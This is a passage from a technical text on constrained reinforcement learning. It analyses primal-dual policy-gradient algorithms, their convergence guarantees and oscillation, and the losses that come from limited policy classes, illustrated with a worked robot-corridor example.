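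The Lagrangian also makes the proof possible. The best analyses of ordinary MDPs rely on an optimal policy being optimal from every step onwards, which fails under a constraint. The algorithm weights the constraint cost by a multiplier and combines it with the reward, so each subproblem becomes an ordinary MDP that it can solve backwards from the last step. It handles ties between policies by mixing the policies from many multiplier updates. The result covers one constraint and finitely many states and actions.

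All of this assumes that the learner can solve the weighted MDP. Paternain and colleagues assume that their learning algorithm comes within a fixed error of the global maximum for every multiplier, although the weighted problem is nonconvex in the policy. Ding and colleagues object that this assumes an oracle for nonconvex optimisation without explaining how to obtain one.

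## When policy-gradient methods reach the global optimum

A policy-gradient method improves a policy in small steps that follow the gradient of its value or, if there are cost limits, of the Lagrangian. It uses only local information, so in a nonconvex problem it could stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. This cannot happen if the agent can use every stationary policy and every policy visits every state. A modified step, the natural gradient, removes the need for every policy to visit every state, but its basic guarantee covers an average over many policies, not the final policy.

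### Why a KKT point is a global optimum

Local methods for constrained problems aim for a KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. This is a feasible policy with a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each limit, such that

- $\lambda_i = 0$ for every limit that the policy does not reach, and
- no small change of policy increases the Lagrangian $L(\pi,\lambda)$ to first order.

The policy $x = y = 1/2$ at the junction passes this test with the multipliers 3 and 2. The slopes there in the $x$ and $y$ directions are

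$$\nabla V_r = (2+y,\ x) = \left(\tfrac52, \tfrac12\right), \qquad \nabla(xy) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right), \qquad \nabla\bigl(x(1-y)\bigr) = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right),$$

and $3 \cdot (\tfrac12, \tfrac12) + 2 \cdot (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12) = (\tfrac52, \tfrac12)$, so the slope of the Lagrangian is zero. The policy reaches both limits, so both multipliers may be positive. No other feasible policy passes. At $(1/4, 1)$, for example, the robot can enter slightly more often and run slightly less often, which keeps the collision cost at $1/4$ and raises the reward.

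In a general nonconvex problem a KKT point may be far from the best solution. Hidden convexity rules this out for a finite CMDP if every policy visits every state. Let $\pi$ be a KKT point with total visit counts $D(s)$, and let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy with visit counts $D^*(s)$. Moving the occupancy measure of $\pi$ a small fraction $t$ of the way towards that of $\pi^*$ changes the reward value by $t\,(V^* - V_r(\pi))$ and each cost by $t\,(V_{c_i}(\pi^*) - V_{c_i}(\pi))$. Differentiating the recovery formula shows that the policy itself changes, to first order, by

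$$t\ \frac{D^*(s)}{D(s)}\,\bigl(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\bigr).$$

This is a small change of policy, so by the KKT test it cannot increase the Lagrangian to first order:

$$V^* - V_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(V_{c_i}(\pi^*) - V_{c_i}(\pi)\bigr) \ \le\ 0.$$

Wherever $\lambda_i$ is positive, $\pi$ reaches the limit exactly and $\pi^*$ does not exceed it, so no term of the sum is positive. Hence $V_r(\pi) \ge V^*$, and $\pi$ is globally optimal.

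The proof divides by $D(s)$, so it requires that every state be visited. Papers usually ensure this with a coverage assumption, which gives every state positive probability under the starting distribution $\rho$. Then $D(s) \ge \rho(s) > 0$ for every policy, and the map between policies and occupancy measures is smooth in both directions. The ratio $D^*(s)/D(s)$ can still be large. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 equally likely starting states, it can approach 10,000, and a small change in occupancy then requires a very large change in policy.

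Ying and colleagues use this argument to prove a convergence rate. They alternate a gradient step on the policy with a step on the multiplier, and prove that the average optimality gap and the average constraint violation both shrink as $T^{-1/3}$ after $T$ rounds. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. General results for problems of this form guarantee only a stationary point, after about $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds. Their assumptions hold for direct parametrisation if every policy's visit count in every state stays above a fixed positive number.

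The converse, that every global optimum is a KKT point, needs a regularity condition such as Slater's. The robot that chooses a speed $a$, with reward $a$, cost $a^2$ and a cost limit of 0, has to stand still. At $a = 0$ the reward has slope 1 and the cost has slope 0, so no multiplier can balance them. The optimum is therefore not a KKT point, and since no other speed is feasible, an algorithm that searches for KKT points cannot find one. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) gives algorithms that converge to a global optimum of general problems with hidden convexity without any such condition.

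### A path to the optimum always exists

Even without coverage, the feasible policies form a connected set. Two policies with the same occupancy measure can differ only in states that neither visits, and changing an agent's behaviour in those states does not affect the reward or any cost.

Müller and Montúfar use this freedom to prove that, in an MDP without cost limits, a continuous path leads from any policy to an optimal one without the reward ever falling. The path follows the straight line between the two policies' occupancy measures, with separate treatment for states that only one of the policies visits. The same path works with cost limits, because every point on a line between two feasible occupancy measures is feasible. Starting from $(0,0)$, where it always takes the detour at the junction, the robot first changes what it would do in the corridor, moving to $(0, 1/2)$ without lowering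 its value. It then increases $x$ to $1/2$, and its value rises steadily from 1 to 2.25.

It follows that the superlevel sets, each containing the feasible policies whose value is at least a given number, are also connected. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for unconstrained problems with a separate set of action probabilities in each state, and for one class of neural-network policies. The paper also notes that the sets can be disconnected if the agent observes only part of the state.

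Connectedness rules out an isolated peak below the global optimum, but it allows a plateau. The value is constant on the first part of the path from $(0,0)$, so a gradient method has no slope to follow along it.

### A trap in an unvisited state

Such a plateau can stop a gradient method if we change one number in the junction example. Suppose walking through the corridor earns 0 instead of 3. The value becomes

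$$V_r = (1-x) + 4xy = 1 + x(4y - 1).$$

The best feasible policy is $(1/4, 1)$, which enters the corridor in a quarter of episodes, always runs there, and earns 1.75. But every policy with $x = 0$ and $y < 1/4$ is a local maximum with value 1. At such a policy the robot would mostly walk if it entered the corridor, so entering would lower its reward. Changing $y$ has no effect because the robot never enters. The slopes are $4y - 1 < 0$ in $x$ and $0$ in $y$, so the policy is also a KKT point, with both multipliers equal to zero.

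The robot can also enter this trap from outside. If it starts at any policy with $x + y < 1/4$ and follows the gradient in very small steps, $x$ reaches 0 before $y$ reaches $1/4$. For example, if it starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$, it ends at about $(0, 0.14)$. The cost limits don't cause this failure, since none of these policies comes near one. The same thing happens in the unconstrained problem, where the best value is 4.

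Coverage removes the trap. If one episode in ten starts inside the corridor, the value is

$$0.9\,\bigl(1 + x(4y-1)\bigr) + 0.4\,y,$$

whose slope in $y$ is at least 0.4 everywhere. The robot learns to run in the corridor even while it avoids entering, and once $y$ exceeds $1/4$ entering pays.

In an ordinary MDP, a designer can arrange this in training without losing optimality, since some policy is optimal for every starting distribution. With cost limits, doing so changes the optimal policy. The optimum of the modified problem is $x = 1/6$, $y = 1$, because the episodes that start in the corridor use up part of the collision limit. If the robot is then deployed where every episode starts at the junction, it earns 1.5 instead of the attainable 1.75.

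Coverage also affects the speed of plain gradient methods. Ding and colleagues analyse one that takes a gradient step on the action probabilities and a step on the multiplier in each round. Their bound on the average error shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$. The bound is also proportional to the numbers of states and actions, and to the square of a coverage ratio. To get this ratio, divide how often the optimal policy visits each state by how often episodes start there, and take the largest result. If the optimal policy spends half its discounted time in a state where one episode in a thousand starts, the ratio for that state is 500 and its square is 250,000. The result also requires the first policy to earn at least as much reward as the constrained optimum, and such a policy usually breaks the limit.

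### Natural policy gradient primal-dual

The plain gradient is small in rarely visited states because it weights each state by its visit frequency. A natural gradient removes this weighting by multiplying the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the agent's behaviour. In a rarely visited state, both the plain gradient and the corresponding entries of the matrix are small, so the frequency cancels.

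The main algorithm in the paper by Ding and colleagues, natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), combines this step with a multiplier update. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. They analyse it for one constraint and softmax policies with a separate parameter for every state and action. When the constraint is written as a cost limit, each round has three steps.

First, the algorithm computes the expected cost of the current policy $\pi_t$ and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the advantage $A_t(s,a)$. The advantage is how much more total $r - \lambda_t c$ the agent would collect by taking $a$ once in $s$ and then following $\pi_t$ than by following $\pi_t$ throughout.

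Second, it multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its advantage:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \ \propto\ \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,A_t(s,a)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and the probabilities in each state are rescaled to sum to 1.

Third, it raises the multiplier if the policy exceeded the limit and lowers it otherwise:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,\bigl(V_c(\pi_t) - b\bigr),$$

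cut off at 0 below and at $2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$ above, where $\xi$ is the slack that some known policy leaves under the limit.

The update in a state does not depend on how often the agent goes there, so NPG-PD escapes the trap in the corridor. From $(0.1, 0.1)$, with the multipliers held at zero and $1/2$ in place of $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, the first three updates give

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
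| $x$ (enter) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| $y$ (run) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

At first the robot enters the corridor less often because it still behaves poorly there. Its behaviour there improves just as fast despite the fewer visits, and entering soon becomes worthwhile.

For rewards and utilities between 0 and 1 per step, $\alpha = 2\log|A|$ and $\eta = 2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt{T}$, the paper proves that

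$$\frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(V^* - V_r(\pi_t)\bigr) \le \frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \left[\frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(V_c(\pi_t) - b\bigr)\right]_+ \le \frac{2/\xi + 4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{T}},$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Neither bound depends on the number of states, the number of actions or the starting distribution. They are worst-case bounds and can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the largest possible value is 10, and an average gap of at most 0.1 takes 49 million rounds according to the first bound.

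The proof copes with nonconvexity by means of an identity called the performance difference lemma. For any policy $\pi$ and any total of rewards or costs,

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) = \sum_s D^*(s) \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The weights $D^*(s)$ are the visit counts of the optimal policy, so they stay the same throughout the run. The gap therefore splits into a separate problem for each state, in which the algorithm chooses action probabilities each round and then receives a score for every action. Multiplicative updates are a standard method for this kind of problem, with known bounds on how far their average score can fall below that of the best fixed choice. The argument does not use the current policy's visits, so coverage is unnecessary.

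### Why the policies oscillate

Both bounds apply to averages over all $T$ policies, so policies that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can cancel the violations of others. How much violation the average hides depends on how the algorithm behaves from round to round.

Take a junction robot that always runs in the corridor and has only the collision limit to observe. It chooses $x$, earns $1 + 3x$ and has a collision cost of $x$, so the best policy is $x = 1/4$ and the optimal multiplier is 3. Running NPG-PD from $x = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 0$, with both effective step sizes equal to 1, gives

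| Round | $x$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 6.93 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 7.45 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 5.25 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.71 | 0 |

By round 5 the multiplier has passed 3, so avoiding the corridor is now better than entering it. But the odds of entering have grown to about 15,000 to 1, and it takes six more rounds to bring them down. During that time the multiplier climbs far above 3, so the robot then avoids the corridor for about 40 rounds, until the multiplier has fallen, the odds have recovered and the cycle starts again.

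Over rounds 1 to 50, the average collision cost is 0.197, below the limit of 0.25, so the measured violation is zero. But in ten of those rounds, the robot collides in at least three quarters of its episodes. If rounds below the limit are not allowed to offset those above it, the average violation is 0.144. No policy in those 50 rounds has an $x$ between 0.11 and 0.76, so the algorithm never comes close to the optimum at $1/4$.

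Smaller steps would not stop the cycling. Let $\mathrm{KL}$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy from the optimal one, a measure of distance between probability distributions that is zero only if they are equal. For this robot, as the steps become very small, the quantity

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\alpha} + \frac{(\lambda - 3)^2}{2\eta}$$

stays exactly constant until the multiplier hits 0 or its cap. The policy and multiplier circle the solution without getting closer. With steps of finite size, each round pushes them slightly further out. The cause is the tie at the optimal multiplier: at $\lambda = 3$ every $x$ gives the same Lagrangian, so nothing pulls the policy towards $1/4$.

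The averages still converge because the multiplier accumulates the excesses. As long as the multiplier stays below its cap, the average excess over $T$ rounds is at most $(\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. If the multiplier is bounded and $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, this bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Lu and colleagues observed such oscillation when they ran NPG-PD on a problem with a single choice between two actions and one constraint, and again on a small grid world with a cliff.

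### What to deploy

The guarantee for NPG-PD also holds for a mixture policy that draws one of the $T$ policies at random. In the run above, an operator who draws one policy and keeps using it has about a one-in-five chance of getting one that makes the robot collide in at least three quarters of its episodes.

Storage is also a problem, since the policies from 10,000 rounds take up 40 gigabytes for a network with a million four-byte parameters. Averaging the occupancy measures would reduce the mixture to one stationary policy, but an operator with a good enough model to do this could have solved the linear program instead. For general problems with hidden convexity, neither averaging the iterates nor sampling from them produces a near-optimal point, according to *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*. Sampling works for a CMDP only because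 drawing a policy at random averages the occupancy measures.

People therefore usually deploy the last iterate, the single policy at the end of training, but the guarantee does not cover it. The robot above collides in nearly every episode if training ends at round 8 and never enters the corridor if training ends at round 30.

Ying and colleagues lower the limit by a small margin and prove that the average violation is then exactly zero after enough rounds, with the same rate for the reward. But this average also lets slack in some rounds cancel excesses in others, so lowering the limit does not by itself guarantee that each policy stays within the original one.

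### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) avoids both the multipliers and the cancellation. Its method, constraint-rectified policy optimization, estimates every cost of the current policy in each round. If all of them are within their limits plus a small tolerance, it stores the policy and takes a step to raise the reward. Otherwise it picks any violated constraint and takes a step to lower that cost. At the end it returns a policy drawn at random from the stored ones.

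For the robot that only chooses $x$, suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the effective step size is 0.1. Ten steps on the collision cost bring $x$ from $1/2$ down to 0.269, just inside the tolerated 0.27, and the algorithm stores this policy. One reward step then raises $x$ to 0.332, and three cost steps bring it back through 0.310 and 0.289 to 0.269. This cycle repeats, so every stored policy has $x = 0.269$, although three of the four policies in each cycle exceed 0.27.

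Every stored policy passed the cost check, so a randomly drawn one cannot greatly exceed a limit unless its cost estimate was wrong. This makes the draw much safer than one from an NPG-PD mixture. However, the reward guarantee holds only on average over the stored policies, and the last iterate has no guarantee.

With natural gradient steps and a separate parameter for every state and action, Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected reward gap and the expected excess over each limit are at most of order

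$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}.$$

The result covers several constraints and any initial policy. Its bound grows with the numbers of states and actions, unlike the bound for NPG-PD. The result does account for estimating values, which requires about $T$ inner updates per round, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates in total.

The tolerance takes over part of the multiplier's role because it sets how far the policy may exceed the limit before the algorithm reacts. In experiments on two simulated control tasks with two constraints each, CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits, while a primal-dual method with a tuned step size swung above and below them. CRPO also worked about equally well over a wide range of tolerances, whereas the primal-dual method was very sensitive to its step size. The tasks were small, and CRPO's developers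 ran the comparison themselves.

### Regularisation and the last iterate

To make the final policy itself converge, an algorithm has to break the tie at the optimal multiplier. Most methods do so by adding a small multiple $\tau$ of the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how random the choice of action is, and it is largest when all actions are equally likely. With this bonus, each multiplier has exactly one best policy. For the robot that chooses only $x$, that policy satisfies

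$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{3 - \lambda}{\tau}.$$

$x$ now falls smoothly as $\lambda$ passes 3, instead of jumping from 1 to 0. It equals $1/4$ at $\lambda = 3 + \tau\log 3$, so finding the right multiplier is enough to find the right policy.

A larger $\tau$ makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the multiplier. With $\tau = 0.1$, a multiplier that is 0.01 too low raises $x$ from 0.25 to about 0.27, while with $\tau = 0.01$ the same error raises it to 0.48. But in general, a larger $\tau$ also sacrifices reward for randomness. Lu and colleagues bound this loss by a multiple of $\tau$.

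Their algorithm also adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ to the dual function. This makes the function strongly convex, so gradient descent converges to its minimum at a geometric rate, but the solution exceeds the limit by $\mu\lambda$. With $\mu = 0.01$ and a multiplier near 3, the robot enters the corridor in about 28 per cent of episodes instead of 25. Setting $\tau$ and $\mu$ proportional to $\varepsilon$ keeps both errors of order $\varepsilon$.

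*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) adds both terms to an algorithm that updates the policy and the multiplier once each per round. The paper tracks a KL divergence plus half the squared error of the multiplier, a distance much like the one that stayed constant in the oscillating example. With regularisation, this distance shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\eta\tau}$ per round until it reaches a small remainder. To make that remainder small enough, the paper takes $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^4$ and $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$, so the method, called RPG-PD, needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds. If the designer tightens the limit slightly in advance, the final policy satisfies the original limit without averaging.

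Their second method, OPG-PD, replaces regularisation with optimistic gradients, which correct each step using a prediction of the next gradient. In the run above, this correction would make the robot react to the rising multiplier before it passed 3, which would damp the cycle. The error then shrinks geometrically, at a rate that depends on the problem.

### One loop or two

The algorithm by Lu and colleagues comes from dual descent, which has two loops. The inner loop takes $K$ natural gradient steps on the entropy-regularised MDP with the multipliers fixed. The outer loop measures the costs of the resulting policy and adjusts the multipliers. After the last adjustment, the algorithm fixes the multipliers, restarts from the initial policy, and takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ policy steps. It returns the resulting policy, so "last iterate" here means a single policy computed from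 the last multipliers rather than the policy at the end of the loop.

The number of outer rounds is roughly $1/(\eta\mu)$, where $\eta$ is the multiplier's step size. Since $\mu$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the total work depends on how large $\eta$ can be.

If the inner loop solves each MDP accurately, which takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, $\eta$ can be of order $\varepsilon$. The total is then about $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors.

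With $K = 1$ the inner loop disappears and the method becomes a primal-dual algorithm like NPG-PD with regularisation. Each policy is then only approximately optimal for the current multipliers. But if the multipliers change slowly, so does the optimal policy for them, and one step from the previous policy is enough to stay close to it. The proof shows that each step reduces the distance to the optimal policy for the current multipliers to at most $(1+\gamma)/2$ times its previous value, apart from the effect of that policy changing. This argument requires $\eta$ to be of order $\varepsilon^4$, which gives a total of $1/\varepsilon^5$ steps.

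The total falls to $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if the algorithm first solves the initial MDP accurately. The policy then begins close to its target, where natural gradient steps roughly square the error instead of reducing it by a fixed factor, so the multipliers can move faster, with $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^{2.5}$. With $K$ inner steps per round, the exponent is $2 + 3/2^K$, or 2.75 for two steps and 2.375 for three. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, one step per round requires ten million evaluations, and accurate inner solutions require ten thousand.

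### The augmented Lagrangian

A quadratic penalty can break the tie without rewarding randomness. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, published in May, keep the multipliers but replace the Lagrangian. For one cost limit the new objective is

$$V_r(\pi) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\max\left\{0,\ V_c(\pi) - b + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\right\}^2 - \frac{\lambda^2}{\kappa^2}\right),$$

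where $\kappa$ is the penalty coefficient. In each round the algorithm maximises this approximately over policies and then updates

$$\lambda \ \leftarrow\ \lambda + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\max\left\{V_c(\pi) - b,\ -\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\right\}.$$

Because the change has a lower bound, the multiplier can fall by at most half when a policy is far below the limit. This prevents the large swings seen in NPG-PD.

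For the robot that chooses only $x$, with $\kappa = 10$, the best response to a multiplier $\lambda$ between 0 and 3 is $x = 1/4 + (3 - \lambda)/10$. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, the first four policies are $x = 0.55$, $0.40$, $0.325$ and $0.2875$. Each round halves the excess over $1/4$, which is 0.0006 after ten rounds. A squared penalty without a multiplier would leave $x$ at 0.55 unless the designer increased the coefficient.

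The same mechanism works at the full junction. At the multipliers $(3,2)$ the ordinary Lagrangian is 2.25 for every policy. If $\kappa$ is at most 8, the augmented version is

$$\frac94 - \frac{\kappa}{2}\left[\left(xy - \tfrac14\right)^2 + \left(x(1-y) - \tfrac14\right)^2\right],$$

which only $x = y = 1/2$ maximises.

Each round still requires maximising a function that is nonconcave in the policy. The function is concave in the occupancy measure, so the proof works with occupancy measures, while the algorithm updates only the policy. If a solver handles each subproblem accurately enough, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds suffice. With a projected gradient method as the solver, the algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations in total. The proof treats the map between occupancy measures and policies as one-to-one, which is true only if the agent visits every state. Consistent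 with this, the group's later comparison lists the method among those that need coverage.

### Comparing the guarantees

The comparison in Lu and colleagues' paper on dual descent includes five further works. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022) and *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin and colleagues, 2023) use two loops. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2023) uses optimistic updates. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro and colleagues, 2024) regularises the multipliers. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) regularises both the policy and the multipliers.

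The table gives the order of the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in both reward and constraints. It omits logarithmic factors where a power of $1/\varepsilon$ dominates. All entries are for finite models with unrestricted stationary policies.

| Method | Constraints | Coverage | Evaluations | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying, Ding and Lavaei | several | yes | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | two loops |
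| Ying, Ding and Lavaei | one | yes | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | two loops |
| Gladin and colleagues | several | yes | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | two loops; only for very small $\varepsilon$ |
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | one | yes (disputed) | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | every action keeps a minimum probability |
| Ding and colleagues, OPG-PD | one | yes | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | constants may be unbounded |
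| Moskovitz and colleagues | several | no | not specified | |
| Montenegro and colleagues | several | yes | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | constants may be unbounded |
| Müller, Alatur and colleagues | several | no | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | episodes of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | several | yes | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | two loops |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate inner loop | several | no | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | two loops |
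| Lu and colleagues, one step | several | no | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | |
| Lu and colleagues, one step, good start | several | no | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | |

The logarithmic rates are far better than the rest in order of growth, which leaves out constants. If a constant can be arbitrarily large, an operator cannot tell from the rate how long to train on a particular problem. Among the single-loop methods that need no coverage and have a stated rate, $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ is the lowest in the comparison.

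The coverage entry for RPG-PD contradicts the original paper, in which Ding and colleagues state that the method does not need a starting distribution that reaches all states. Their main convergence theorem supports this claim, because its constants contain no term for that distribution. However, the corollary that gives the $1/\varepsilon^6$ rate includes an unspecified problem-dependent constant, so the theorem alone does not settle whether the claim holds. They also say that the method extends readily to several constraints, although they analyse only one.

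All these counts are for an algorithm that can compute the values of its current policy exactly or almost exactly. An algorithm that has to estimate these values from episodes needs many more interactions than the table shows.

Lu and colleagues also compared their single-loop method with five earlier ones in a small finite environment. They searched over settings for each method and kept only settings whose final policy violated the constraint by at most 0.001. Their method reached the optimum fastest and did not oscillate. They leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

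## Neural networks and other limited policy classes

The global guarantees for policy-gradient methods assume that the agent can set its action probabilities in each state separately. A neural network cannot do this because it computes all its action probabilities from one set of weights, so an update that improves its behaviour in one state usually changes its behaviour in others. A CMDP restricted to such policies can have local optima far worse than the global optimum and a duality gap, even if the model is finite and the agent may randomise.

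The linear program relies on the average of two occupancy measures being the occupancy measure of some available policy. The recovery formula gives a policy with this averaged measure. That policy is available if every stationary policy is, but a limited policy class may not contain it.

### One parameter for two decisions

Suppose the junction and the corridor look identical to the robot's camera, and that the same command, "go ahead", means entering at the junction and running in the corridor. A robot without memory must then go ahead with the same probability $\theta$ in both places, so $x = y = \theta$ and

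$$V_r = 1 + 2\theta + \theta^2, \qquad \text{collision cost} = \theta^2, \qquad \text{delay cost} = \theta(1-\theta).$$

| $\theta$ | Collision cost | Delay cost | Reward value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 1.5625 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4/7 | 0.327 | 0.245 | 2.469 |
| 3/4 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 3.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

In the $(u,v)$ plane of running and walking probabilities, the unrestricted policies fill a triangle. The tied policies form only the curve $v = \sqrt{u} - u$ inside the triangle. This curve bends, so it is not convex. For example, mixing $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$ equally gives a robot that runs in half of its episodes and never walks. The recovery formula turns this mixture into $x = 1/2$, $y = 1$, which the robot cannot follow because it would have to act differently in two places that look the same.

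A network has many more parameters, but the same restriction arises whenever it gives similar outputs in two states where different actions are best. With the original limits of $1/4$ on each cost, the restriction does no harm, because the tied robot can follow the best policy, $x = y = 1/2$. But if the operator lowers the delay limit from 0.25 to 0.24, the unrestricted optimum falls by 0.02, while the tied robot has to reduce $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 and its value falls from 2.25 to 1.96. One bit of memory would avoid this loss, since a robot that has already moved once must be in the corridor.

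### A feasible set in two pieces

Now suppose the operator's only constraint is that the delay cost be at most $3/16$. The tied robot meets this constraint when $\theta(1-\theta) \le 3/16$, so the feasible set is two separate intervals, $[0, 1/4]$ and $[3/4, 1]$.

The best policy in the lower interval is $\theta = 1/4$, with a value of 1.5625. It is a KKT point because the reward has slope 2.5 there and the delay cost has slope 0.5, so a multiplier of 5 balances them. The global optimum is $\theta = 1$, which never walks and has a value of 4. An algorithm that changes $\theta$ in small steps can get from $1/4$ to $1$ only by violating the limit on the way, where the delay cost is as high as $1/4$.

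The robot that can tell the two places apart has a safe route from $(1/4, 1/4)$, which is to raise $y$ to 1 and then $x$ to 1. Its delay cost falls from $3/16$ to 0 and stays there, while its value rises from 1.5625 to 1.75 and then to 4. Tying the two probabilities removes this route.

There is no duality gap in this example. With a multiplier of zero the best tied policy is $\theta = 1$, which is feasible, so the dual value is also 4. A zero gap therefore does not rule out bad local optima. Nor does it make the Lagrangian easy to maximise. At a multiplier of 5 the Lagrangian is

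$$\tfrac{31}{16} - 3\theta + 6\theta^2,$$

which falls until $\theta = 1/4$ and then rises. Gradient ascent from any smaller $\theta$ ends at 0, where the Lagrangian is 3 below its maximum at $\theta = 1$.

The remedies that work when action probabilities can be set separately fail here. If one episode in ten starts in the corridor, to meet the coverage requirement, the slope at $\theta = 0$ is still $-2.1$. With a single parameter, a natural gradient, as in NPG-PD, only rescales the slope, so it leads to the same policy.

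### A duality gap that mixing closes

When the collision limit of $1/4$ is restored, $\theta$ can be at most $1/2$, which excludes the whole upper interval. The best tied policy is then $\theta = 1/4$, with a value of 1.5625.

The dual value is higher. At the multipliers 3 and 2 the Lagrangian equals

$$1 + 3 \cdot \tfrac14 + 2 \cdot \tfrac{3}{16} = 2.125$$

for every $\theta$. No other multipliers give a lower bound, because a mixture of tied policies attains this value within both limits. It uses $\theta = 4/7$ with probability $49/64$ and $\theta = 0$ otherwise:

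$$\tfrac{49}{64} \cdot \tfrac{16}{49} = \tfrac14, \qquad \tfrac{49}{64} \cdot \tfrac{12}{49} = \tfrac{3}{16}, \qquad \tfrac{49}{64} \cdot \tfrac{121}{49} + \tfrac{15}{64} \cdot 1 = 2.125.$$

These are its collision cost, delay cost and reward value. The duality gap for a single policy is therefore $2.125 - 1.5625 = 0.5625$.

An operator who can store both settings and draw one at random before each episode loses nothing. But $\theta = 4/7$ alone breaks both limits, with a collision cost of 0.327 and a delay cost of 0.245. An operator who draws only once and installs the result permanently has a 77 per cent chance of installing $\theta = 4/7$.

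More generally, the dual value of a limited class is the best value that mixtures of its policies can achieve, if the class is closed and bounded and some mixture stays strictly below every limit. This value lies between that of the best single policy in the class and the unrestricted optimum $V^*$. In this example it equals $V^*$, which the robot with separate probabilities reaches at $x = 7/16$, $y = 4/7$. If the robot's controller also capped $\theta$ at $1/2$, the best mixture would use $\theta = 1/2$ three quarters of the time and earn 1.9375, which is less than $V^*$.

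### How much a rich class can lose

The tied robot is an extreme case, and defenders of duality methods can reply that a large network comes close to any policy. Paternain and colleagues make this precise. They call a class $\varepsilon$-universal if, for every policy $\pi$, it contains a policy $\pi_\theta$ such that

$$\sum_a \bigl|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{in every state } s,$$

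with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. Let $D_\theta$ be the dual value of the class, $B_0$ a bound on the reward per step, and $B$ a bound on each constraint reward or cost per step. If the unrestricted problem satisfies Slater's condition, their theorem states that

$$V^* \ \ge\ D_\theta \ \ge\ V^* - \bigl(B_0 + B\,\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1\bigr)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

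Here $\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal multipliers after tightening every limit by $B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and larger when meeting the limits requires giving up more reward.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because small differences in behaviour accumulate. If two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, their occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1, differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Converting these scaled measures into values as the paper defines them requires a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the proof omits, so the bound should contain $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

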